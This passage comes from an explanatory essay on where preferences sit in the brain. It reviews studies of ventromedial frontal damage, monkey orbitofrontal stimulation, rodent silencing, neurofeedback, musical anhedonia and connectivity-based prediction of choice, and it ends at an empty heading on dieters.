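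Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*, followed up with a larger experiment on 15 people with ventromedial damage, 8 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 23 healthy people. The items were fruits, vegetables, colours, landscapes and puppies, with 12 in each category. Participants chose between every possible pair within each category once. The researchers ranked each person's items by how often the person chose them, then counted each choice of a lower-ranked item over a higher-ranked one as an error.

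The ventromedial group made more errors than either of the other groups. They did not do significantly worse when picking the longer line, the older face or the purest blue, so they did not have a general difficulty with comparing things. The problem also appeared in all five categories, as we would expect if the damaged area handled value for many kinds of goods.

The patients took about as long to choose as healthy people did, and like healthy people they generally chose faster when two items were far apart in their ranking. They should have been unusually fast if they were acting on impulse, and should have either hesitated over every pair or picked quickly without caring if everything had come to seem equally good. Henri-Bhargava and colleagues concluded that the patients probably did compare values, but that the value of each item shifted from one choice to the next.

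These experiments are not fully independent, because seven of the 15 ventromedial patients had also taken part in Camille and colleagues' study and three in Fellows and Farah's. The results held when the researchers excluded those three.

### Telling circular preferences from changeable ones

Counting contradictions cannot distinguish a person whose preferences really are circular from one who keeps changing their mind. Suppose someone ranks three songs A, B and C in that order, and picks the higher-ranked song of any pair 90 per cent of the time. If they choose once from each pair, the three choices have a 9 per cent chance of forming a circle. If they pick the higher-ranked song only 70 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 21 per cent, although the ranking is the same.

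Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences during decision making*, used a test that can distinguish unstable preferences from intransitive ones. It starts from what they call the mixture model, in which a person always chooses according to a transitive ranking of the options, but the ranking can change from one choice to the next. The probability of choosing A over B is the total probability of all the rankings that put A above B.

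This model limits how circular a person's choices can be. Suppose A is above B in 70 per cent of someone's rankings, and B is above C in 70 per cent. Since 70 + 70 is 40 more than 100, at least 40 per cent of the rankings must have both features, and all of those put A above C. So the person should choose A over C at least 40 per cent of the time. In general,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

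and the same must hold for every other ordering of the three options. This condition is called the triangle inequality.

Someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60 per cent of the time, chooses A over C 40 per cent of the time. The sum is then 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, and they pass the test. If each figure is 70 per cent, the sum is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, and they fail, which means that no mixture of transitive rankings could produce their choices.

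The dividing line is two thirds. A flat hunter could reach it by thinking only of rent on a third of occasions, only of space on another third and only of location on the rest. With the rankings PQR, QRP and RPQ from the earlier example, they would choose P over Q, Q over R and R over P two thirds of the time each, even though every choice would follow a transitive ranking. Passing the test therefore does not show that someone has a common scale for rent, space and location. It does not even show that they have preferences, because a person who tossed a coin for every choice would also pass (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5).

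### Unstable but not abolished

Yu and colleagues tested 13 people with ventromedial damage, 10 with other frontal damage and 20 healthy people. Half of the patients had been injured more than ten years earlier. Everyone chose between artworks, between brands of chocolate bar and between gambles. None of the choices was obvious, because the artworks and chocolate bars were close in popularity and the gambles all had the same expected payoff.

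In each category, participants chose 15 times between the items in each of the ten pairs that five items make, which gave the percentages needed to apply the triangle inequality. They also chose once from every pair in a larger set of 10 or 11 items, so that the researchers could count contradictions as in earlier studies.

| Group | People | Significant violations of the triangle inequality | Contradictory choices | Noise in the decision model |
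|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage | 13 | 0 of 39 tests | 9.93% | 0.12 |
| Other frontal damage | 10 | 1 of 30 tests | 9.09% | 0.07 |
| Healthy | 20 | 5 of 60 tests | 5.71% | 0.09 |

No patient with ventromedial damage significantly violated the inequality in any category. The percentages satisfied it in 34 of their 39 tests. In the other five, the departures were small enough to be due to chance, though one was borderline. The few significant violations came from the other groups. With a 5 per cent threshold, about three of the healthy group's 60 tests could fail by chance.

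The patients were not choosing at random, which matters because coin-tossing would also pass the test. But the damage did not leave them all with equally strong preferences. One patient's choices contradicted each other significantly more often than healthy people's did, yet this patient rejected the least popular of the five artworks in 93 to 100 per cent of its pairings. Another was much closer to chance and chose the favourite artwork over the least popular one only 60 per cent of the time.

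The last column of the table comes from a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total that moves towards one of two thresholds, one for each option. The total moves faster when the options are further apart in the person's ranking, and random noise pushes it back and forth. When Yu and colleagues fitted this model to people's choices and response times, only the noise differed between the groups. It was clearly higher after ventromedial damage than after other frontal damage, but only just significantly higher than in healthy people (p = 0.047).

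The contradictions are weaker evidence that the ventromedial area is special. Patients with other frontal damage contradicted themselves almost as often, unlike in the earlier studies. Yu and colleagues suggest that the gambles may explain this, because other frontal areas help people deal with risk. They also point out that three patients with ventromedial damage stood out individually, even after a correction for multiple tests, while none of the patients with other frontal damage did.

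Suppose damage made Ana's weight for bitterness drift between 0.5 and 3.5 instead of staying at 2, with every value in that range equally likely. She prefers tea only when the weight is below 0.8, so she would choose coffee 90% of the time and tea 10% of the time. Each choice would follow from the values she had at that moment. A model that gave coffee and tea one fixed score each would capture her usual preference but not the drift.

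These results count against the idea that a preference exists only in the ventromedial area. If the brain could value things only there, patients would have to rely on habits or rules of thumb, which often break transitivity. Yu and colleagues think it more likely that several regions contribute to value and that the others can partly make up for the loss. The striatum and hippocampus are plausible candidates, and hippocampal damage also makes people's choices less consistent.

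But the patients had not lost the whole area. In Henri-Bhargava and colleagues' study, ten of the 15 had damage on only one side of the brain, so the undamaged side may have compensated. The patients had also had time to recover, so the results do not show what would happen if a healthy person suddenly lost the area. The results also fit the value-making network, in which removing some of the integration units makes preferences erratic but does not eliminate them.

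The area might also keep preferences stable without computing value. Yu and colleagues suggest that it could help people remember what they chose before, or keep the same set of preferences active throughout an experiment. Someone who lost that ability would still value coffee and tea, but would have to work out which they preferred each time they chose.

### Changing what a juice is worth

Stimulation avoids some of these problems because it is brief and the same animal can be tested with and without it. But in the OFC, neurons that respond to the value of grape juice lie among neurons that respond to the value of apple juice, so an electrode cannot stimulate one group alone. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues got around this in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* (2020) by making use of the fact that offer value cells adapt to the range of values available.

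Suppose grape juice offers range up to a value of 6 and apple juice offers up to a value of 2, and the cells for each juice fire 20 times a second for the best offer of that juice. Each extra spike per second stands for a value of 0.3 in the grape cells but only 0.1 in the apple cells. A current that adds two spikes per second to both groups should raise the value of grape by 0.6 and that of apple by 0.2, so the monkey should become more likely to choose grape. If the experimenter swapped the ranges, the same current should make it favour apple.

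The researchers tested this prediction in two monkeys over 97 sessions. In a random half of the trials, they applied a 50-microampere current to the OFC for one second while both offers were on the screen. As predicted, the current tended to shift choices towards whichever juice had the larger range, and the shift grew with the difference in ranges. The monkeys also responded faster, as they normally do when an offer is worth more to them.

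This is stronger evidence than a simple change in behaviour, because a current that only distracted the monkeys or moved their eyes to one side would not be expected to favour the juice with the larger range. In some cases the researchers ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and the electrode in the same place, changing only the amounts on offer, so neither the electrode's position nor the monkey's taste in juice explains the effect.

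In another experiment, the monkeys saw the two offers one after the other. A current of at least 100 microamperes during one offer made them favour the other, as if it had disrupted their valuation of the offer on the screen. The current also made their choices less consistent, but only when applied during the second offer. Since a monkey cannot compare two offers until it has seen both, Ballesta and colleagues suspected that the current had also disrupted the comparison.

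Such a strong current can reach fibres of passage in nearby white matter, so the comparison might have occurred elsewhere. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) addresses this problem by using currents of only 5 to 15 microamperes, which are unlikely to affect other regions. In two monkeys, the current made choices noisier when applied during the second offer (42 sessions) but not during the first (49 sessions). The relative value of the juices did not change.

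In one session, the monkey treated one drop of its preferred juice as worth about 2.1 drops of the other, with or without the current. Like the patients, it kept its preference but followed it less consistently. When an offer of the less preferred juice was worth 20 per cent more to the monkey than the alternative, it would take that offer about 94 per cent of the time without the current and 85 per cent with it, according to the fitted curves and ignoring any bias towards the first or second offer.

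| Current (microamperes) | Favours the juice with the larger range | Favours the offer shown without the current | Makes choices noisier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 | No | Slightly at most | Yes, during the second offer |
| 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100 or more | No | Yes | Yes, during the second offer |

Oddly, weak and strong currents made choices noisier, while medium currents did not. The researchers suggest that a weak current mainly activates inhibitory neurons, which upsets the balance the comparison depends on, while a medium current also activates other neurons and preserves the balance. They call this speculation, and it needs a direct test.

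The experiments provide good evidence that activity in the OFC influences how much a monkey values an offer and how well it compares two offers. They do not show that the OFC does this alone, and according to the 2022 paper, other areas may take part in the comparison. In an announcement from WashU Medicine, where the work took place, Padoa-Schioppa suggested that the same circuit is responsible for every choice based on subjective preferences, probably including whom to marry. The experiments cannot support that claim, because they tested only three monkeys choosing between juices.

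### Rats and mice

In rodents, researchers can silence a region with optogenetics, in which a virus carries a gene into neurons so that light can switch them on or off. If the orbitofrontal cortex is where animals compare values, silencing it should impair their choices. Laboratories have reported conflicting results on whether it does.

Kuwabara, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues used light to silence the lateral orbital area in seven mice that were choosing between water and sugar water. In every mouse, choices became noisier and the relative value of the two drinks varied erratically between sessions. Most of the mice also fell back on habits, such as licking on one side or repeating their last choice. The light had no effect in three mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein needed for silencing.

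Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found no change in how six rats chose between flavoured food pellets when the medial orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) was silenced. The group had already silenced the lateral OFC in rats without affecting their choices, but the medial OFC is closer to the area where human scans show value signals. On average, the rats treated one pellet of the preferred flavour as worth about 1.65 of the other, whether the medial OFC was active or not, and silencing it made their choices no noisier. The experiment could have detected a change of about a tenth in that ratio.

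The rats' preferences also remained transitive. If a rat will trade one banana pellet for two bacon pellets, and one bacon pellet for 1.5 grain pellets, it should trade one banana pellet for three grain pellets. The exchange rates were about equally consistent in this way whether or not the medial OFC was silenced.

A failure to find an effect could mean that the light did not silence enough neurons. To check, Gardner and colleagues gave four of the same rats a task in which each successive pellet required more lever presses. Silencing the medial OFC made the rats give up sooner, although they ate just as much when food was freely available. So the light did affect behaviour that depends on the area. The rats seem to have become less willing to work for food without changing which food they preferred.

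Kuwabara and colleagues object to the earlier experiment on the lateral OFC because the virus tends to infect rats less reliably than mice and the method of silencing was weaker. They also object that the earlier researchers tested choices first and ran their check later, when the virus had had longer to take effect. The timing objection is weaker against the medial experiment, which lasted about eight weeks and showed no sign of an effect emerging over time.

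A difference between species is not the whole explanation either. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* reports that inhibiting the OFC did impair rats' choices between drinks, and so did inhibiting the dorsomedial striatum, which receives signals from the OFC. These choices may therefore depend on both regions and on the connection between them.

Gardner and colleagues think that several circuits can support a familiar choice, and that the OFC matters most when an animal has to work out the value of something new or changed. If so, silencing the OFC should disrupt a rat's choices more when it first meets a combination of foods than after weeks of practice. It would also limit what these experiments can show about human preferences, because all the animals had long training, while people often choose between things they have never compared.

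### Training a pattern of brain activity

Researchers can't usually put electrodes into healthy people's brains, but they can train people to change their own brain activity. In *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region Led to Opposite Emotional States* (2016), Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues used this training to change how much people liked particular faces. They targeted the cingulate cortex, which includes the ACC, because its activity had best predicted ratings of faces in a pilot with three people.

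The experiment had four main steps:

1. Participants rated 400 faces from 1 to 10. For each person, the researchers selected 15 faces with neutral ratings for training and 15 more for comparison.
2. Participants rated faces again in a scanner, and the researchers built a decoder that predicted each person's ratings from the pattern of activity in the cingulate cortex.
3. On three days, participants saw the training faces in the scanner and tried to make a green disk as large as possible by somehow changing their brain activity. A larger disk earned them more money. For 12 people, the disk grew when the pattern resembled the one for faces they liked. For another 12, it grew when the pattern resembled the one for faces they disliked.
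4. Participants rated the faces again.

None of the participants knew what the disk measured. When the researchers explained it afterwards and asked them to guess which group they had been in, their guesses were no better than chance.

The first group came to like the training faces more, and the second came to like them less. The average change was about 1.4 standard deviations in the first group and nearly 1 in the second, both large compared with the differences between people. Ratings of the comparison faces did not change significantly. Six other people who saw the same images without feedback also showed no significant change, though a modest change could easily go undetected in a group that small.

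The two trained groups are the better comparison because they had the same instructions, saw the same kind of display and earned similar amounts. If people simply came to like whatever accompanied money, both groups should have liked the faces more. People whose activity moved further in the trained direction tended to show a larger change in ratings, with a correlation of 0.57 after the researchers removed the difference in direction between the groups.

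The groups differed in the pattern of activity across voxels in the cingulate cortex, but not in the region's average activity. Measuring only the average would therefore have missed the difference between learning to like a face and learning to dislike it. This fits the idea that a preference can be located in one region and still be distributed across many neurons within it.

In the published paper, Shibata and colleagues conclude that the pattern in the cingulate cortex "suffices to determine" whether people like a face more or less. An earlier draft used "causally determines". Even the milder wording is stronger than the evidence. The feedback disk depended only on activity in the cingulate cortex, but participants could use any mental strategy to change it, so activity in other regions may also have changed.

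The researchers looked for such changes by testing whether activity in 37 other regions could reconstruct what the decoder read from the cingulate cortex. None did so nearly as well as the cingulate cortex itself, though a second analysis found weaker traces in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex. These analyses could detect only activity that varied with the decoder's output, so they could not rule out other changes that helped to alter the ratings. Nor could they show where the brain stored the new liking after training ended. That would require scanning people before and after training to see which regions, and which connections between them, had changed.

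## People who get no pleasure from music

If a preference can depend on the link between two brain regions, some people should lack that preference even though both regions work normally. People with specific musical anhedonia seem to fit this description. They perceive music as well as anyone else and enjoy other things, but get little or no pleasure from music.

A team at the University of Barcelona first described the condition. The team attributes it to reduced communication between the brain areas that process sound and those that respond to reward, according to *Understanding why music is not rewarding for everyone*, a statement from the university's neuroscience institute, UBneuro.

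### How researchers identify it

The main tool is the 20-item Barcelona Music Reward Questionnaire. According to Neuroscience News' *When Music Falls Flat*, it covers five ways music can be rewarding: evoking emotion, regulating mood, bringing people together, making them want to move, and giving them something new to seek out. People with musical anhedonia generally score low on all five.

Estimates of how common the condition is depend on the cutoff researchers use. UBneuro reports that about 10 per cent of people have very low scores, while McGill University's *Lack of joy from music linked to brain disconnection* reports that 3 to 5 per cent have the condition itself.

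A low score is not enough for a diagnosis, because the person might have amusia, a difficulty in perceiving music, or might be depressed and get little pleasure from anything. *White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* (Loui, Patterson and colleagues, 2017) shows how researchers exclude these explanations in the case of BW, a 53-year-old man who enjoyed visual art but not music. BW scored −9 on a scale where the comparison group averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Yet he got 80.6 per cent on a test of music perception, almost the same as the group's average of 81.4 per cent.

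BW also answered true-or-false questions about physical pleasures. On the items about sound, such as whether a parade had ever excited him, about 91 per cent of his answers indicated a lack of pleasure, against 20 per cent for the comparison group. On the other items, the figures were 22 and 17 per cent. He therefore had no general loss of pleasure, although his indifference may extend beyond music to other sounds.

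Questionnaires depend on people describing themselves accurately, but the Barcelona team's first experiment also measured involuntary bodily responses. People with the condition lacked the responses that pleasant music normally produces, though they responded normally to winning money. Someone who only claimed to dislike music would find it hard to produce that pattern.

However, the condition may not remove every kind of musical enjoyment. *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged*, a 2025 study, found that people with musical anhedonia wanted to move to rhythms as much as other people did. This is surprising given their low questionnaire scores for movement. Perhaps they respond to a rhythm when a researcher plays it but rarely seek one out.

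### Music and money in the scanner

In *Neural correlates of specific musical anhedonia* (2016), Noelia Martínez-Molina and colleagues directly tested the idea of a weak link. They divided 45 healthy people into three groups of 15, with low, average or high sensitivity to music. Participants listened to musical excerpts in an fMRI scanner and rated their pleasure as the music played. They also played a gambling game in which they could win or lose real money.

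The gambling game shows whether the reward system itself is at fault. In the low-sensitivity group, the nucleus accumbens responded less than usual to music but normally to money. If it had responded weakly to both, the simplest explanation would have been that it was less responsive in general.

This group also had weaker functional connectivity between the right auditory cortex and the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. People who enjoyed music more than average had stronger connectivity than ordinary listeners. Because connectivity differed at both extremes, the finding is harder to dismiss as a peculiarity of one group.

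The researchers grouped participants by how much they enjoyed music, so a weak accumbens response to music in the group that enjoyed it least is roughly what we would expect whatever the cause. The normal response to money and the weaker coupling are more informative. Together they suggest a real case like that of Ana and Ben, whose preferences differed only because of their connection weights. But groups of 15 are small, and a difference between group averages does not show that every person with the condition has weak coupling.

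### The fibre pathways

Functional connectivity cannot show whether the physical pathway also differs. Researchers have looked for such differences with diffusion imaging, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres.

*White Matter Microstructure Reflects Individual Differences in Music Reward Sensitivity* (Martínez-Molina, 2019) examines a route from the auditory cortex to the nucleus accumbens through the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) in 38 healthy people. In people who were more sensitive to music, water moved less freely along the fibres between the right auditory cortex and the OFC. Results were similar for the fibres between the OFC and the accumbens, where this movement also correlated with how strongly the accumbens had responded to music in earlier scans, but not with its response to money.

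The difference between music and money suggests that a more responsive reward system doesn't fully explain these results. But it is unclear why a pathway between the OFC and the accumbens should matter for music and not for money, since it doesn't begin in the auditory cortex and presumably carries information about many rewards. Some participants may also have been in the 2016 study, because the earlier scans used the same kinds of task.

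Loui and colleagues compared BW's pathways with those of 46 other people. The pathway from his left auditory cortex to his left accumbens had a smaller volume than theirs, as the weak-link account predicts, but this difference did not remain statistically significant after correction for the number of pathways tested. The only difference that did was in the pathway between the left auditory cortex and the left anterior insula, where water movement was more strongly aligned in one direction in BW than in the others. Researchers often take that as a sign of a well-organised pathway. BW was also more than 30 years older than the average comparison participant, and white matter changes with age.

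Within the comparison group, the volumes of ten pathways together did not significantly predict how much people enjoyed music. For the pathway between the right auditory cortex and the right accumbens, where the 2016 study suggests the effect should be clearest, a larger volume went with less enjoyment after accounting for the other pathways. That result was not significant after correction, so it isn't good evidence against the account, but it doesn't support it either.

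Matthews, Lumaca and colleagues, in *Music reward sensitivity is associated with greater information transfer capacity*, point to problems with the standard diffusion methods that earlier studies used. In musicians, they linked sensitivity to music with dorsal and motor pathways, so the relevant wiring may include much more than a single route from auditory regions to reward regions. The pathway studies are compatible with a weak link between those regions, but they would not establish one without the scans of brain activity.

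### Changing how much people like music

Researchers can test whether these circuits affect enjoyment by stimulating them. Robert Zatorre's laboratory in Montreal did this with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil outside the head sends magnetic pulses into the brain. According to McGill University, the pulses can either excite or inhibit the targeted area. The researchers targeted the left dlPFC because it can influence the striatum, which lies too deep for the coil to reach directly.

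Compared with sham stimulation, exciting this circuit increased people's pleasure in music, their bodily signs of emotion and the amount they would pay for the music. Inhibiting the circuit reduced all three. The change in what people would pay is especially relevant to preferences because it means the stimulation altered how much they valued the music, not only how they described their feelings.

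*Unraveling the Temporal Dynamics of Reward Signals in Music-Induced Pleasure with TMS* (Mas-Herrero, Dagher and colleagues, 2021) combined the same stimulation with fMRI in 17 people. Excitation again increased pleasure and inhibition reduced it. People with larger changes in accumbens activity also had larger changes in pleasure and motivation. Changes in the coupling of the accumbens with frontal and auditory cortex also predicted changes in pleasure.

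This is the best evidence that activity in the circuit affects how much people enjoy music, but the researchers stimulated the prefrontal cortex, not the link between the auditory cortex and the accumbens. That link may have changed because activity in the accumbens changed. Mas-Herrero and colleagues conclude that the accumbens is indispensable for musical pleasure, which goes further than their results, because raising and lowering its activity does not show what would happen without it.

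*Exploring the Effects of Brain Stimulation on Musical Taste* found no effect when researchers applied a weak electric current to the same prefrontal area. Such currents are less focused than magnetic pulses and affect neurons less strongly, so both results can be right. But the null result suggests that not every kind of stimulation there easily shifts musical taste.

### From music to food and faces

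In a 2025 review, *Understanding individual differences to specific rewards through music*, Ernest Mas-Herrero, Robert Zatorre and Josep Marco-Pallarés extend the account to other rewards. In their model, as Neuroscience News summarises it, how rewarding something is depends on how well the reward system works overall and how well it interacts with the brain areas that perceive that kind of thing.

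An example with invented numbers shows what this implies for preferences. Suppose an ordinary listener's reward system responds to song A with a strength of 8, to song B with 6 and to a small cash prize with 5. Halving the strength of the whole reward system would halve all three responses and keep their order, but halving only the link from hearing to reward would lower the songs to 4 and 3, below the cash prize.

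| Listener | Song A | Song B | Cash prize | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 6 | 5 | A, B, prize |
| Weak reward system | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | A, B, prize |
| Weak link from hearing | 4 | 3 | 5 | Prize, A, B |

The listener with the weak reward system enjoys everything less but still ranks the options in the same order. (Their choices might still change if the options had drawbacks, such as effort, that did not shrink along with the enjoyment.) A weak link between the auditory cortex and the reward system reverses the listener's preference between music and money, even though both regions work normally. If the model is right, whether someone prefers one thing to another can depend on the strength of a link.

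If the model is right, there should be other specific anhedonias. Marco-Pallarés suggests that some people may get no pleasure from food because the areas that process food are weakly connected to the reward system, but this is so far only a possibility. The most direct parallel comes from studies of autistic children, cited by McGill University, in which voice-sensitive areas were less strongly coupled with the reward system. This may explain why the children did not find voices pleasant, though the evidence is also correlational.

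Another prediction, according to ZME Science's *Why some people don't feel anything at all listening to music*, is that strengthening the link between hearing and reward should increase pleasure. The stimulation experiments are encouraging, but they did not show that a person with musical anhedonia can come to enjoy music. Marco-Pallarés says in *For some people, music doesn’t connect* that the team has not yet tried to reverse such disconnections. The researchers also do not know whether the condition is stable throughout life. Twin research suggests that genetic differences account for up to 54 per cent of the variation in how much people enjoy music, but this does not establish whether the genes affect the link, the reward system or something else.

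### Whether weak coupling is a cause

Weak coupling might be a result of not enjoying music rather than the cause. Coupling can change with what a person is hearing, even though their nerve fibres stay the same. *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans* found that the striatum was more strongly coupled with the left dlPFC when people heard pleasant music than when they heard unpleasant music.

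Attention could have a similar effect. Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Connectivity of Auditory, Motor, and Reward Networks*, found reduced coupling between auditory and reward areas when people worked on cognitive tasks with music in the background. Someone who is bored by music may treat it as background even in an experiment about music. Martínez-Molina and colleagues had participants keep rating their pleasure, which would have made the excerpts harder to ignore, but people can rate music without being absorbed in it.

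One way to avoid this problem is to measure coupling before the music starts. Mori and Zatorre (2024), in *State-dependent connectivity in auditory-reward networks predicts peak pleasure experiences to music*, measured coupling between auditory and reward areas in 49 people during a silent period just before the music. It predicted how much pleasure they would get from the music, and that pleasure could not have caused the earlier coupling. However, people who were looking forward to the music might have had both stronger coupling and more pleasure, and someone who had never enjoyed music would have had little to look forward to.

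Physical differences in the pathways would not show whether weak pathways cause the lack of pleasure or result from it, either. Years of listening and playing could strengthen a pathway, and avoiding music could leave it weak. Researchers would need to scan children before their musical tastes had formed, then follow them.

### Shared input

Auditory cortex and the accumbens might also be correlated because both follow the music. Suppose activity in the auditory cortex follows the music exactly, and activity in the accumbens is *g* times the same signal plus random noise with the same variance as the signal. The correlation between the two regions is then

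r = g / √(g² + 1)

The correlation is about 0.71 when *g* is 1 and about 0.45 when *g* is 0.5. The formula is the same whether the signal reaches the accumbens through the auditory cortex or by a route that bypasses it. A scan would show reduced coupling in either case, but the link between the two regions would be weak only in the first.

This also means that the two main findings of the 2016 study are not fully independent. An accumbens that responds less to music will usually correlate less with the auditory cortex while music plays, because less of its activity varies with the music. Mori and Zatorre's result avoids this problem because it was measured in silence, though changes in alertness could still have affected both regions.

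### Choosing between two songs

Musical anhedonia affects the enjoyment of music as a whole, but most musical preferences are between one song and another. In the table above, the weak link moves both songs below the cash prize but leaves song A ahead of song B. The overall strength of a link can therefore explain why someone would rather have money than music, but not why they prefer one song to another.

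Valorie Salimpoor and colleagues studied preferences between songs by asking people how much they would pay for unfamiliar 30- to 60-second clips. *Brain Connectivity Networks and the Aesthetic Experience of Music*, a review, reports that activity and connectivity in the striatum accounted for how much people would spend, and that the right accumbens contributed most. According to National Geographic, activity in the cortex alone did not predict the bids. These findings extend the account from music in general to particular songs, but they are again correlational and could reflect a response to songs people already liked.

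Salimpoor thinks people like different songs because they have heard different music before. Someone raised on jazz learns different musical rules from someone raised on heavy metal, and the brain uses these rules to anticipate what comes next. *Surprise-related activation in the nucleus accumbens interacts with music-induced pleasantness* offers some support for a link between pleasure and anticipation. At surprising moments in the most pleasant of three pieces, the accumbens was more strongly coupled with the auditory cortex in listeners who felt more pleasure. If learned expectations decide which song a person likes, much of the difference between jazz fans and metal fans could lie in the auditory and frontal cortex, where the brain stores and applies those expectations. The link to the accumbens may then be much the same in both groups.

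### A shared destination

Even if a weak connection does cause musical anhedonia, the brain could still value things in a few regions. In the 2025 review's model, information from different senses travels by different routes to a shared reward system. The accumbens could still value music, food and money on one scale but receive too little information about music. A localist might say that the regions at both ends work normally, and that the connection only carries information to the place where preferences form, as a phone line carries a voice to a listener.

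The comparison is imperfect because a phone line only carries a message, while the strength of this connection also helps determine how much the person values music. But, as in the coffee example, the preference could depend on connection strengths and still have a single location if all the decisive synapses were on neurons in the accumbens. Scans that average activity over thousands of neurons cannot show whether those synapses are there, in the auditory cortex or somewhere along the route through the OFC.

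## Connectivity as a predictor of choice and of changed preferences

Musical anhedonia is unusual, and most people's preferences differ less sharply. If connections shape preferences in general, ordinary differences in connectivity should help predict what people choose and how easily their preferences change. Researchers have looked for this relationship in choices between gambles, snacks, faces and sums of money.

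### Predicting choices from a scan at rest

In a typical prediction study, people first lie in an fMRI scanner for several minutes without doing a task. The researchers correlate the signals of every pair of brain regions, which gives 30,135 correlations per person for 246 regions. The participants later make choices, and the researchers look for a formula that predicts each person's choices from their correlations.

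Having far more correlations than people makes chance findings likely. If none of the 30,135 correlations had anything to do with choice, about 1,500 would still pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05 in a sample of 40 people. If they were also independent of one another, the strongest would correlate with choice at about 0.6 by chance. A formula built from these chance findings would fit those 40 people very well and be useless for anyone else. Researchers therefore fit the formula on some people and test it on others. In the leave-one-out version, they fit it on 39 people, predict the score of the 40th, and repeat this for each person.

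In *Pre-acquired Functional Connectivity Predicts Choice Inconsistency*, Madar, Kurtz-David and colleagues (2024) scanned 40 people at rest and then gave them a series of risky choices. They wanted to predict how much each person's choices contradicted one another, not which risks the person liked.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers shows how to measure this. In *The Neural Computation of Inconsistent Choice Behavior*, Kurtz-David and colleagues describe a task in which people spend a budget on two kinds of ticket, one that pays if a coin lands heads and one that pays if it lands tails. Suppose heads tickets cost 1 token and tails tickets cost 2, and someone with 12 tokens buys 2 heads tickets and 5 tails tickets. They could have bought 5 heads and 2 tails for only 9 tokens, so they apparently prefer what they bought. Then the prices swap, and the same person buys 5 heads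 and 2 tails, although 2 heads and 5 tails would now cost only 9. If the person likes having more tickets, no fixed ranking of the options can explain both purchases.

Madar and colleagues compared models that used only value and motor regions with models that could use the whole brain. Both kinds predicted inconsistency significantly better than chance. The whole-brain models relied mostly on connectivity between value and motor areas. This supports the researchers' hypothesis better than the first result does, because those models could have used connectivity between any other pair of regions.

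But a statistically significant prediction can still be a poor one. With 40 people, a correlation of about 0.31 between predicted and actual scores would ordinarily be significant, but it would account for only a tenth of the variation between people.

The external check is also limited. The researchers took a neural network already trained on the connectivity of 37,000 people, adjusted it using their own data, and again got significant predictions. The 37,000 scans contained information about how connectivity varies from person to person, but not about how it relates to inconsistent choice. The network had to learn that from the same 40 people. A stronger check would apply the finished model to new people who had done the same task.

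The scan came first, so the choices cannot have caused the connectivity. Something else could have caused both, such as drowsiness, which might alter a resting scan and also make people careless half an hour later. Even if the link between value and motor areas matters, it may affect only how reliably people act on their preferences. Someone's preference for coffee over tea could be located entirely in the vmPFC, and they could still sometimes pick tea because of noise in the signal between the vmPFC and motor areas.

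### Preferences that change after a choice

After choosing between two things they like about equally, people tend to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Psychologists call this choice-induced preference change. The traditional explanation, cognitive dissonance, is that people feel uncomfortable about having rejected something they like as much as what they chose, and reduce the discomfort by changing how much they like each one.

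A statistical artefact can produce the same pattern when no preference has changed. Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 2.20 dollars to someone and a bag of nuts is worth 1.80, but bids are imprecise and on the first day the person happens to bid 2 dollars for each. The experimenter treats this as a hard choice because the bids are equal. The person usually takes the chocolate because they like it more. When they bid again, their bids will on average be 2.20 and 1.80, so the chosen item seems to have gained 20 cents and the rejected one to have lost 20.

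In *Effective brain connectivity at rest is associated with choice-induced preference formation*, Voigt, Murawski and colleagues (2020) controlled for this by varying the order of bids and choices. Twenty-two hungry people bid between 0 and 4 dollars for snacks. For some pairs of snacks, they then chose one and bid again, while for other pairs they bid twice before choosing. Choosing could not have caused a gap between two bids made before it, so the researchers subtracted that gap from the gap for the first set of pairs.

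A real effect remained on average, but only for hard choices and only for items that people remembered choosing or rejecting. Choosing an item raised its value for 55 per cent of participants, by an average of 26 cents, and lowered it for the other 45 per cent, by an average of 27 cents. Rejecting an item had a more consistent effect, lowering its value for 73 per cent of participants.

Voigt and colleagues asked whether connectivity could explain these differences. They applied dynamic causal modelling to eight minutes of resting brain activity recorded before the task. For each person, they estimated the influence of each of four regions (the ACC, the vmPFC, the left dlPFC and the left hippocampus) on itself and on the other three, 16 influences in all. They then tested which of these varied with the size of the preference change.

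In people whose bids for an item fell more after they rejected it, the left dlPFC excited the vmPFC less. The 95 per cent interval for this effect, −0.86 to −0.01 hertz (the unit these models use for the strength of an influence), only just excluded zero. The same link tended to be weaker in people who came to value chosen items more, but the interval for that effect included zero. The evidence was clearer for the ACC's influence on the vmPFC, which was weaker in people whose bids fell more after rejection and stronger in people who bid consistently when no choice came between bids.

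Voigt and colleagues suggest that a strong link from the dlPFC makes a new valuation depend on the old one, so that a single choice changes the valuation little. With a weaker link, the brain may compute a new value during the choice and give less weight to the item's earlier value. They acknowledge that resting connectivity may differ from connectivity during a choice, which leaves this explanation untested.

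The model failed to predict left-out people's scores for chosen items. For rejected items, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.34, which the paper reports as significant, although with 22 people a correlation ordinarily has to reach about 0.36 to be significant even in a one-sided test. Mehler and Kording's objection also applies to the model, because a fifth region that drove several of the four could make the estimated influences misleading.

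### Dieters and the weight of health

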